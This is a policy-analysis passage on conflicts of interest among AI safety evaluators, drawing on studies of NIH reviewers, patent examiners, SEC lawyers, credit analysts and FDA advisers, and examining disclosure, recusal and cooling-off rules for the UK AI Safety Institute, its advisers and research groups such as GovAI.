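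Li found both bias and better information. Each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, so a 20% chance would become about 20.6%. Raising quality by a quarter of a standard deviation would have had the same effect. But reviewers were also better at identifying good applications in their own area. By Li's measure, the correlation between an application's quality and how reviewers judged it was more than 50% higher when the applicant worked in the same area as at least one permanent member.

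According to the draft, the quality of the research NIH funded would have fallen by 2% to 3% if it had treated these applicants as unrelated to the influential members. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a figure of around 3% for the published version. The gain from expertise is modest, and Li concluded in 2017 that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

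The main weakness is that the study measures quality by citations. If reviewers favour a fashionable subject, and the scientists who work on it cite one another a lot, those scientists' applications will score well partly because the subject is fashionable. Li also told the American Economic Association that a clubby field may put off students who don't belong, and the work they would have done would never appear in her data.

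In her theoretical model, a committee can learn from a biased reviewer only while the bias stays below a certain level. Above that level, it can't tell whether the reviewer is recommending a project for its quality or out of preference, so the reviewer's expertise is wasted. Boudreau (2026) surveys the published randomised experiments in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* and observes that research on cause and effect in peer review is still limited.

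### Patent examiners and the law firms that hire them

Unlike Li's reviewers, patent examiners often have reason to hope for a job with the firms whose applications they judge, because many leave the US Patent and Trademark Office for law firms that file on behalf of inventors. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann studied just over a million applications from late 2001 to 2015. Examiners who later joined such firms had handled 7% of these applications. Supervisors have to approve examiners' decisions, but this is mostly a formality, and the law firm's name appears prominently on the correspondence.

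Within each specialist unit, the office assigns applications more or less at random, so examiners can't choose easy ones from a firm they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how an examiner treated the firm that later hired them with how the same examiner treated other firms, so an examiner's general skill or leniency would not distort the result. They also allowed for each firm's usual success rate.

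Patent examiners' grant rate for their future employers was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. Examiners were also more lenient toward other firms where they might have hoped to work. In the strictest comparison, the grant rate was 5 points higher for other firms in the same postal area as the future employer. The future employer's advantage averaged 7.4 points in years of weak job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth.

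An examiner might have admired a firm's work and then applied for a job there for that reason. To check this, the researchers looked at where examiners had gone to college, since people often look for work nearby. Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old colleges, while examiners who stayed were not. Perhaps the best evidence is that patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations than others. If the examiners had been recognising unusually good inventions, those patents should have been cited at least as often.

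These examiners seem to have been good at their jobs otherwise. Overall, the patents they granted received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by colleagues who stayed. An office that refused to hire people likely to leave might therefore make fewer biased decisions about particular firms but judge other applicants less well. Tabakovic and Wollmann couldn't measure this trade-off, which is the study's main limitation for anyone deciding whom to hire.

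### Lawyers and credit analysts

At the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, the prospect of a later job seems to have been associated with tougher enforcement. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. By the end of data collection, about 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms. An earlier draft, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), describes the method more fully.

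The researchers measured toughness by the size of the damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. They couldn't judge it by who won, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement. Lawyers who left for any private firm won larger damages in cases that had them, but did not differ clearly on the other two measures.

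The pattern was stronger for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. When a firm's experience with this work was at the 75th percentile rather than the middle of the range, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely. The human-capital account would predict this, since such firms have the most use for someone who knows how to bring a hard case.

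To allow for skill, deHaan and colleagues accounted for whether lawyers had attended an Ivy League law school, how long they had worked at the SEC and how likely they were to leave. They also argued that if ability explained everything, good lawyers who left for other kinds of firm should have been tough too. This argument isn't conclusive, because firms that specialised in SEC cases may have been better at spotting the toughest lawyers, but the agency gets tougher enforcement under either explanation.

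However, some outcomes were weaker when the lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff. The study's biggest weakness is that it covered only cases that the SEC had filed. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have persuaded colleagues not to bring a case. In a published response, Hayes (2015) discussed how the study measured job incentives and regulatory oversight.

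deHaan and colleagues also looked at people moving the other way, which other studies of later jobs leave out. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were neither systematically tougher nor more lenient than their colleagues.

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely a company is to repay its debts, and their analysts sometimes leave to work for companies they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. If every agency raises a company's rating, the company has probably become safer, but favouritism is more likely if only the agency whose analyst is about to join the company rates it higher. The comparison also requires no assumptions about the analyst's skill.

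Credit rating analysts inflated their ratings of companies that later hired them. Tabakovic and Wollmann put the effect at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings, which they considered modest. The ratings also became less informative when judged against market measures of the companies' credit quality. The inflation was measured against another agency's ratings, which aren't necessarily correct, and a private agency faces market pressures that a government office doesn't.

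Cornaggia and colleagues found no sign that the analysts had inflated ratings for other companies, whereas patent examiners seem to have favoured several possible employers. This may be because an analyst who is about to leave already knows who the new employer will be, while an examiner may still be looking.

Kempf (2020), in *The job rating game*, found a more encouraging effect among analysts who rated securitised debt, which bundles many loans together. Investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts, and analysts became more accurate as their chance of being hired rose. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, an earlier version of the paper also found that analysts favoured future employers about as much as in the other credit study. The prospect of a job can therefore improve an analyst's work overall but worsen it when the future employer is involved.

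### Drug advisers with ties to one company or several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. Some members have been paid by the drug's maker, its competitors or both. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at meetings from 1997 to 2011. She compared members with and without these ties, using a statistical model that could adjust for other factors.

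Pham-Kanter reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which a tie multiplies them. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting for the company.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | *p*-value | Chance of voting for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
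| None | 1 | – | 50% |
| Only to the drug's maker | 1.49 | 0.03 | 60% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 54% |
| On an advisory board only for the maker | 4.97 | 0.005 | 83% |

AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened* describes a later talk in which the same researcher, now named Genevieve Kanter, also put the overall difference at about 10 percentage points.

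The figures don't quite establish that several ties cancel each other out. The odds ratio of 1.16 for members with several ties, with a *p*-value of 0.48, implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 1.75. That range includes 1.49, the odds ratio for members with one tie, so the bias might be just as large in both groups. The interval for advisory-board members is also very wide, from about 1.6 to 15.

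The study's main weakness is that companies choose whom to pay. A company is more likely to invite a doctor onto its advisory board if the doctor already thinks well of its drug, and that doctor might have voted the same way without the money. Pham-Kanter's comparison can't fully rule this out because it has no separate measure of whether the vote was right.

Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found more mixed results on the same kind of committee. Members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but significantly less likely to under a broader one. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than financial conflicts did. After Congress passed a law that effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise on the committees fell sharply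 and votes for approval rose, neither of which was intended.

A review of 18 studies, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, also found mixed evidence about the link between financial conflicts and members' votes. But members of the public who spoke at the meetings were consistently more likely to support the drug if they had financial conflicts, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. These speakers may have come because they already supported it.

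A person can also be tied to a company through an organisation they belong to. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at committee members who were active in advocacy groups and measured how common it was for drug companies to fund those groups. They didn't test whether the funding changed anyone's vote. AI governance research groups have a comparable tie when their donors have invested in an AI company.

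### Results by type of tie

| Tie | Study | Direction of effect | How the study allowed for skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the same subject | Li | Favours related work, but judges it more accurately | Compared applicants with the same number of related reviewers; measured quality by citations |
| Future job with the firm under review | Tabakovic and Wollmann | More lenient | Compared the same examiner's treatment of different firms |
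| Future job with the company being rated | Cornaggia and colleagues | More lenient | Used other agencies' ratings of the same company |
| Possible job at an investment bank | Kempf | More accurate | Used two sources of change in the chance of being hired |
| Future job at a law firm that opposes the regulator | deHaan and colleagues | Tougher, with exceptions | Adjusted for education, experience and likelihood of leaving |
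| Past job at a private law firm | deHaan and colleagues | No systematic difference | Compared them with other lawyers at the SEC |
| Money from one drug company | Pham-Kanter | More favourable to that company | Compared them with members without ties, using a statistical model |
| Money from competing drug companies | Pham-Kanter | No clear effect | The same comparison |

Bias is clearest when evaluators judge a firm in which they have a financial interest. Wanting an outside job in general seems to do less harm, and may even improve their work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that whether a revolving door is desirable can depend on the agency. It also cites research suggesting that moves by the heads of SEC divisions may expose regulators to cultural bias. That needn't contradict deHaan and colleagues, who studied trial lawyers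 rather than senior officials.

### Applying the results to AI safety institutes

An AISI tester who hopes to join Anthropic is in much the same position as a patent examiner who hopes to join a law firm. The tester may face a greater temptation. Patent examiners with two years' experience earned about $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, and newly qualified patent attorneys could earn up to $160,000, whereas AISI staff have turned down packages worth millions. But AISI's testers work in teams, so a colleague may notice if one of them goes easy on a developer, whereas patent examiners mostly decide alone. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

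AISI doesn't usually judge GovAI, which is normally an ally or a source of ideas. A tester who hopes to return to GovAI is therefore in a different position from someone judging a future employer, and the studies of future employers are weak evidence about whether someone from GovAI would test OpenAI's models fairly. The patent study's figure of 12.6% to 17.6% shouldn't be used as an estimate of how research groups affect AI evaluations.

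AISI judges a research group when the group applies for a grant or contract, or when AISI assesses a method that the group helped to invent. Li's study is the best guide to both situations. It suggests that a reviewer who knows the work will favour it somewhat but will also be better at spotting which parts are good. By her figures, excluding these reviewers would do slightly more harm than good.

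AI evaluation differs from medical research in ways that could reverse this result. Li measured the effect of adding one related member to a committee of perhaps 25 to 50 people, many of whom worked on something else. If most of AISI's reviewers learned the subject from the same few groups, they might all share one bias, and consulting more of them wouldn't remove it. The field is also small, so the people who cite a method may be the ones who promoted it. AISI would do better to check a method against later events, such as whether a model that scored badly on a hacking test turned out to be good at hacking.

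AISI also makes too few decisions to repeat Li's study. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of applications needed in each group, related and unrelated, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is the average success rate and *δ* is the difference between the groups. AISI would need roughly 70,000 applications in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 20.6%, about the size of the effect Li found, but only about 84 to detect a rise from 20% to 40%. Its grant records could therefore reveal large favouritism but not a bias as small as the one at NIH.

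The drug studies raise the possibility that an adviser with ties to several research groups would be less biased than one with ties to a single group. Even if this is true of competing drug companies, it may not be true of research groups, which often share donors and board members. Ties to GovAI and CSET might affect an adviser more like two payments from the same company than like payments from two rivals.

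Past jobs at private firms made no systematic difference among the SEC's recruits, which is somewhat reassuring about people who join AISI from research groups. But the sample was small, and a lawyer who defended banks was doing it for a client, while someone who spent years at a research group because they feared an AI catastrophe is more likely to bring that conviction with them. The weaker outcomes for lawyers who joined firms full of former SEC staff may be a closer comparison, because former colleagues now work at both AISI and the research groups.

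In a discussion paper on academic promotion committees, Zinovyeva and co-authors found that people who served alongside more accomplished colleagues put in more effort and adjusted their criteria. An expert from a research group who joins an AISI team could improve the whole team's work in this way, or could spread a mistaken standard to it. The paper also found that serving on a committee reduced evaluators' own later research, especially in the social sciences and humanities, which include much AI governance research. A group that lends its best people to AISI may see a similar drop in their research.

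None of the studies in the table measures the choice of what to evaluate. NIH reviewers scored the applications scientists sent them, patent examiners ruled on the applications firms filed, and deHaan and colleagues couldn't observe the cases the SEC never brought. A similar study of AISI would therefore miss any influence research groups had on which dangers it tests for.

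## Disclosure, recusal and cooling-off rules

Conflict-of-interest rules cover shares, contracts and later jobs in detail, but rarely cover the choice of which dangers to study. An institute can ask people to disclose an interest, sell it, stand aside from decisions that affect it (recusal) or wait before they take a new job (a cooling-off period). All four measures work best on an interest that somebody can name and date, such as a shareholding.

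### Ian Hogarth's terms as chair

Hogarth had invested in several AI companies before he became chair in June 2023. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out what he agreed with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official. Four of his investments were directly within the scope of his new job. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and kept a shareholding in Stability AI but arranged to make no personal gain from it. DSIT considered his stake in Faculty, which later worked with AISI, out of scope, but he sold that too.

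The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, whenever the sale took place. If a stake was worth £1m when he became chair and £3m when he sold it, he would have received £1m. This was a sensible rule because shares in a private company can take months to sell, and without it he could have profited from anything AISI did in the meantime that made the company look good.

Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share inside information with his outside businesses. He kept his job at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed not to take part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within AISI's scope. He could still benefit as a small, passive investor in a shared fund.

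These terms cover money thoroughly but evaluations less so, since the recusal applies to what AISI buys and not to which models it tests or what it publishes. This limit is defensible in Anthropic's case, because Hogarth had no shares in the company left to protect after the sale. The terms also don't cover ties to research groups, but Hogarth had no known ties of that kind to declare.

DSIT's February 2025 update to the register listed his appointment as ending in December 2025. He is still chair, so the update doesn't show his terms of service since December.

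### Matt Clifford's terms and the missing entry

The terms that DSIT published for Matt Clifford go further by requiring him to leave any discussion of a matter in which he had a financial interest. He also had to stay out of discussions where a non-financial interest "might suggest a danger of bias".

The second rule could cover a tie to a research group, such as Clifford's relative's job at GovAI. Nobody can sell a family relationship or a former job, so it makes sense to ask how the tie might affect a particular decision. But the test is vague, and the terms don't make clear who applies it. A critic of GovAI might have seen a serious danger of bias in Clifford discussing a GovAI proposal, even if Clifford saw none.

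These terms came with his job as the Prime Minister's AI opportunities adviser, which began in January 2025. He had been on AISI's advisory board since November 2023, and the register gives no separate terms for that role. DSIT wrote only that it didn't expect the two roles to conflict.

Clifford's shares in Faculty show why separate terms would have helped. He agreed to try to sell them only when he became opportunities adviser, so he still owned them more than a year after he joined AISI's board. The public can't tell whether he had any say in AISI's dealings with Faculty. He had sold all the shares by February 2025. His terms capped the price at the shares' value when he signed, so he couldn't gain from a later rise but could lose from a fall.

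DSIT also barred him from investment decisions at his venture capital firm, Entrepreneur First, while he was an adviser and for ten weeks afterwards. The bar could end while government plans he knew about were still secret, but when he left he also had to discuss with the permanent secretary whether he still had inside information.

A register is useful only if it is complete. In January 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment* revealed that Clifford had sat on the advisory board of Hakluyt Capital, which invests in AI companies, while he was writing the government's AI plan. His published register didn't list the role. DSIT told the newsletter that he had left the firm, but the firm's website still listed him. Hakluyt Capital then said he had stepped down that week. Clifford said the role was unpaid, and that he had attended no meetings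 and given no advice on any AI company.

The article suggests that DSIT was more to blame than Clifford, despite its headline. Democracy for Sale understood that he had told DSIT about the role and that DSIT had left it out. It also understood that DSIT had withheld details of Entrepreneur First's investments because they were commercially sensitive. That may justify withholding a company's finances, but it hardly explains omitting an advisory post that anyone could find on a website. The register that DSIT updated the following month still listed his previous outside roles as "None declared".

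### GovAI's own policy

Research groups need rules too, because a person with two roles could favour either organisation. On its governance page, GovAI asks staff and affiliates with "moderate or strong" conflicts to stand aside from the decision. It also asks those with strong conflicts to keep their opinions to themselves, which is useful because a respected person can bias colleagues without voting. But GovAI doesn't define "moderate" or "strong" there, or say whether it publishes recusals.

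The rest of the page seems to be out of date. It describes GovAI as a project under the legal authority of Effective Ventures, a charity associated with effective altruism, until GovAI can become independent. It also names Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind as chair of the advisory board, which was to become the board of trustees. By the time of its report for 2025, GovAI had its own five-member board, which didn't include Dafoe.

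The old arrangement raised a more serious conflict than the new one, because the chair worked for a company whose models AISI tests. A reader who relied on the page would think GovAI was closer to Google than it now appears to be. The recusal policy may still apply, but the page is poor evidence that it does. GovAI could fix this by dating the page and listing its current board. It could also add a rule for secondments, which the page doesn't mention.

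According to the page, GovAI accepts no donations from for-profit organisations. This policy prevents AI companies from funding it directly, but still allows money from donors who have invested in those companies and grants from a government institute to which GovAI lends staff.

### British rules on jobs after government

Staff who leave AISI may need permission for their next job. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which the government updated in October 2025, apply for two years after someone leaves the senior civil service and normally for one year after a more junior post. The rules cover the risk that officials might be "influenced" by hopes of a job with "a particular firm or organisation", which includes research groups such as GovAI as well as companies such as OpenAI.

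Only the most senior officials must apply every time. Others need to apply if, for example, they:

- had official dealings with the new employer in their last two years;
- made decisions that affected it;
- saw commercially sensitive information about its competitors;
- would lobby the government on its behalf.

An AISI researcher who had worked with GovAI on safety cases would meet the first condition. The department could approve the move, delay it by up to two years, or attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying or on commercial dealings with the researcher's old department. Permanent secretaries normally have to wait at least three months.

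The rules can limit what people do in a new job, but they can't undo any favours an official did beforehand. They are also hard for outsiders to check, because departments publish summaries of decisions about senior officials but not about more junior ones. If Tom Reed held a junior grade at AISI, the public would have no record of whether his move to GovAI needed approval.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted the most senior cases, closed in October 2025, and the Civil Service Commission took over its work on officials. Stuart (2025), the commission's head, wrote in *Advising on exits* that departments still handle the vast majority of applications themselves. The commission will also design regular audits of how they do this, according to Civil Service World's *Politicians won't be part of new civil service revolving-doors regulation system*. These audits could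 help with the junior cases that outsiders can't see. Civil Service World's *Reforms alone not enough warns final Acoba chair* reported the old committee's last chair's warning that restructuring alone wouldn't be enough.

### American and European rules

American law is stricter about an employer's financial interests. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal officials to take part in a particular matter, such as a grant decision, that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The law also treats some others' financial interests as the official's own, including those of a spouse, a current employer and any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. Agencies can grant waivers in some cases.

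Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and some non-profits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years, and the agency can extend the posting by up to two more. The conflict-of-interest law still applies to these staff, so a researcher on loan from RAND to the US centre couldn't help decide whether RAND should get a grant unless the agency issued a waiver.

An exemption in the ethics regulations lets someone on leave from a university work on a general policy that affects the university only as one of many similar institutions. The exemption wouldn't cover someone on leave from a research group outside a university.

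Under the regulations, officials should also consider standing aside from specific cases that involve an organisation they worked for in the past year. Once they leave government, they must never represent anyone else before it on a grant, contract or similar case in which they played a substantial part. They can still take a job with the organisation involved.

The EU's AI Act relies more on disclosure. It creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and requires every expert on the panel to publish a declaration of interests. Members must be independent of companies that provide AI systems or models, but not of research groups, so someone from GovAI could qualify. Readers could find that tie in the expert's declaration, but they can't find such ties for most of AISI's advisers.

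### The Lords inquiry into capture and groupthink

A declaration of past employment doesn't show whether an institute hears from anyone who disagrees. *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, warned that officials without enough technical knowledge might rely on a narrow pool of private-sector experts. It said that "groupthink", by which it meant a dominant view that nobody systematically challenges, could cause similar problems. It cited a parliamentary report on the lessons of the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq war.

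The committee called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". It still wanted closer links with industry, provided that DSIT and regulators introduced stronger safeguards. It suggested four:

- Measure how new policies and standards affect competition.
- Use red teams, which are people whose job is to attack a proposal, along with outside critics.
- Train officials so that they depend less on outside experts.
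- Publish proposed technical standards and benchmarks for consultation.

The second and fourth suggestions would help most with research groups, because they bring in people who don't share the authors' assumptions. Neither would work if the institute chose all its critics from the same few groups.

The committee also examined Hogarth's appointment. After speaking to him and the permanent secretary, it was reassured that the government took his conflicts seriously, and it saw no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy. But DSIT hadn't given the public enough information about the safeguards or set a deadline for confirming that they were complete. The committee wanted a public statement within six months of any such appointment. Hogarth's register now describes his safeguards in some detail but omits the dates of his sales.

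In the government's brief reply on this subject, Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, agreed that guarding against conflicts of interest was important. She wrote that everyone who joined AISI's research unit had to declare their conflicts, and that AISI handled these through a process the permanent secretary had agreed. This part of her reply didn't address the six-month statement or the proposal for red teams. The closest she came to answering on groupthink was a promise elsewhere in the reply that AISI would appoint "a diverse range of sociotechnical experts", meaning people who study technology together with its effects on society.

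According to CoinGeek, the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, said she regretted that the government hadn't publicly committed to "strengthening governance measures to guard against regulatory capture".

### Proposals for outside auditors in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules for organisations outside government that check AI companies' safety claims. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, disclosure of financial and advisory ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between auditors and the companies they audit. It also says that lead auditors shouldn't own shares in the companies they audit, and that auditing firms should avoid depending too heavily on one client. Other industries sometimes limit a single client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but the paper suggests that AI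 auditors might need a higher limit because they have so few potential clients.

The proposals could affect some of the people who wrote them. Ten of the 48 authors worked at GovAI, METR or the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and METR already tests companies' models. These ten know the practical problems well, and they proposed limits on work that their own organisations might want. But the cooling-off periods cover only moves between auditors and companies, so they wouldn't apply to somebody who moved from GovAI to AISI.

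Cooling-off periods can be expensive in a small field. Suppose 200 people are able to test advanced models, each stays in a job for three years, and every move triggers a wait. The share of them waiting at any time is:

share waiting = length of wait / (length of wait + time in each job)

| Length of wait | Share waiting | People out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.7% | 15 |
| 1 year | 25% | 50 |
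| 2 years | 40% | 80 |

The real loss would be smaller than in these invented figures, since many moves wouldn't trigger a wait and people could do other useful work while waiting. But even a quarter of the loss in the middle row would be about 12 people, as many as the US centre employed in 2024. British departments should first try to find other work for an official who has to wait, and may pay compensation if there is none. A year's full pay at AISI's top salary below its senior leaders would cost £145,000.

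Brundage and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that people who have recently left AI companies could do a narrow technical task as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit. This would keep their skills available, although the lead auditor might end up merely signing off on the subcontractor's work. An institute could treat recruits from research groups similarly, letting them run a test that their old group designed but not decide whether to adopt it.

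*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, that evaluators and AI company staff share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce an ideological "monoculture". Kalkar and colleagues accept that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but consider political and ideological ones harder to identify and contain. They don't think evaluators need to be free of values, as long as those values don't decide the result in advance.

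Several proposed safeguards don't require anyone to judge an evaluator's beliefs. Lawmakers would decide which risks need independent evaluation, and evaluators would record their methods before they began testing. A separate fund would collect money from companies and choose the evaluators. Evaluators might also receive occasional practice cases mixed in with real ones, without knowing which were which.

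Preventing evaluators from choosing which risks to test would directly limit a research group's influence, but it would also give politicians more control over what gets tested. The paper is not a neutral source on this choice. It argues that current proposals focus too narrowly on catastrophe, and two of its authors work at Humane Intelligence, an AI evaluation company that could benefit if governments required a wider range of tests.

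American states have so far concentrated on financial ties. An Illinois law will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028, and Kalkar and colleagues report that auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of those companies. Someone from a research group could meet both conditions and still share that group's assumptions.

### A secondment followed by a grant

A hypothetical case shows how the rules would work together. The Marlow Centre, a non-profit research group, lends a researcher, Ellen, to an AI safety institute for a year and continues to pay her salary. In March she helps write the institute's call for research proposals and suggests including a testing method that the centre invented. In July the centre applies for £400,000 to develop it. Ellen recuses herself, but one of the people scoring the applications was once a three-month fellow at the centre.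 The centre wins the grant, and in January Ellen goes back to run the project. The grant provides a fifth of the centre's £2m income that year.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's declarations on joining | Ellen's employer | Any later change, unless she has to update the form |
| Selling shares, as Hogarth did | Nothing, since she owns none | Her job at the centre |
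| Clifford's rule on non-financial interests | The grant decision, and perhaps her work on the call | Anything that nobody recognises as a danger of bias |
| GovAI's recusal policy, if the centre copied it | Her part in the centre's decision to apply | Decisions inside the institute |
| British rules on later jobs | Little, if she counts as the centre's employee throughout | Her return to the centre |
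| US conflict law | The grant decision, because the centre employs her | Probably her advice on which subjects to fund |
| The EU's public declarations | Her tie to the centre, if she sat on the scientific panel | Whether the tie affected her advice |
| Auditor rules from Brundage and colleagues | The centre's dependence on the institute for 20% of its income, if the rules covered grants | Her return, since the centre isn't an AI company |

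Britain's rules on jobs after government service fit Ellen's case badly. The *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* list civil servants seconded to other organisations but don't mention people seconded into government. Ellen may therefore not count as a former civil servant under the rules, and she isn't looking for a new job anyway. A secondment agreement could impose conditions, such as a ban on working on any grant the institute awarded during her secondment. Britain doesn't seem to have published the agreements for GovAI's secondments, so outsiders can't check whether they include such a ban.

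It is also debatable whether Ellen's interest is financial. She owns no part of the centre and would receive the same salary whether or not it won the grant. But if the centre would have had to cut her job without the grant, the money matters a great deal to her. The institute should treat her interest as financial, because Clifford's stricter rule would then apply and nobody would have to argue about whether she was biased.

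Her advice in March probably helped the centre more than a vote in July could have. She had no application to recuse herself from at that point, and she may have suggested the method because it was the best available. The institute could have published a draft of the call and asked for comments, as the Lords committee proposed for technical standards, then had someone without ties to the centre choose the final subjects. Barring the centre from applying would have been simpler, but the institute might have lost the people who understood the method best, and research groups would have had less reason to lend their staff.

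The scorer's fellowship is easier to deal with. A declaration form that covered training programmes as well as jobs would reveal it, and the institute could then have someone else score the centre's application.
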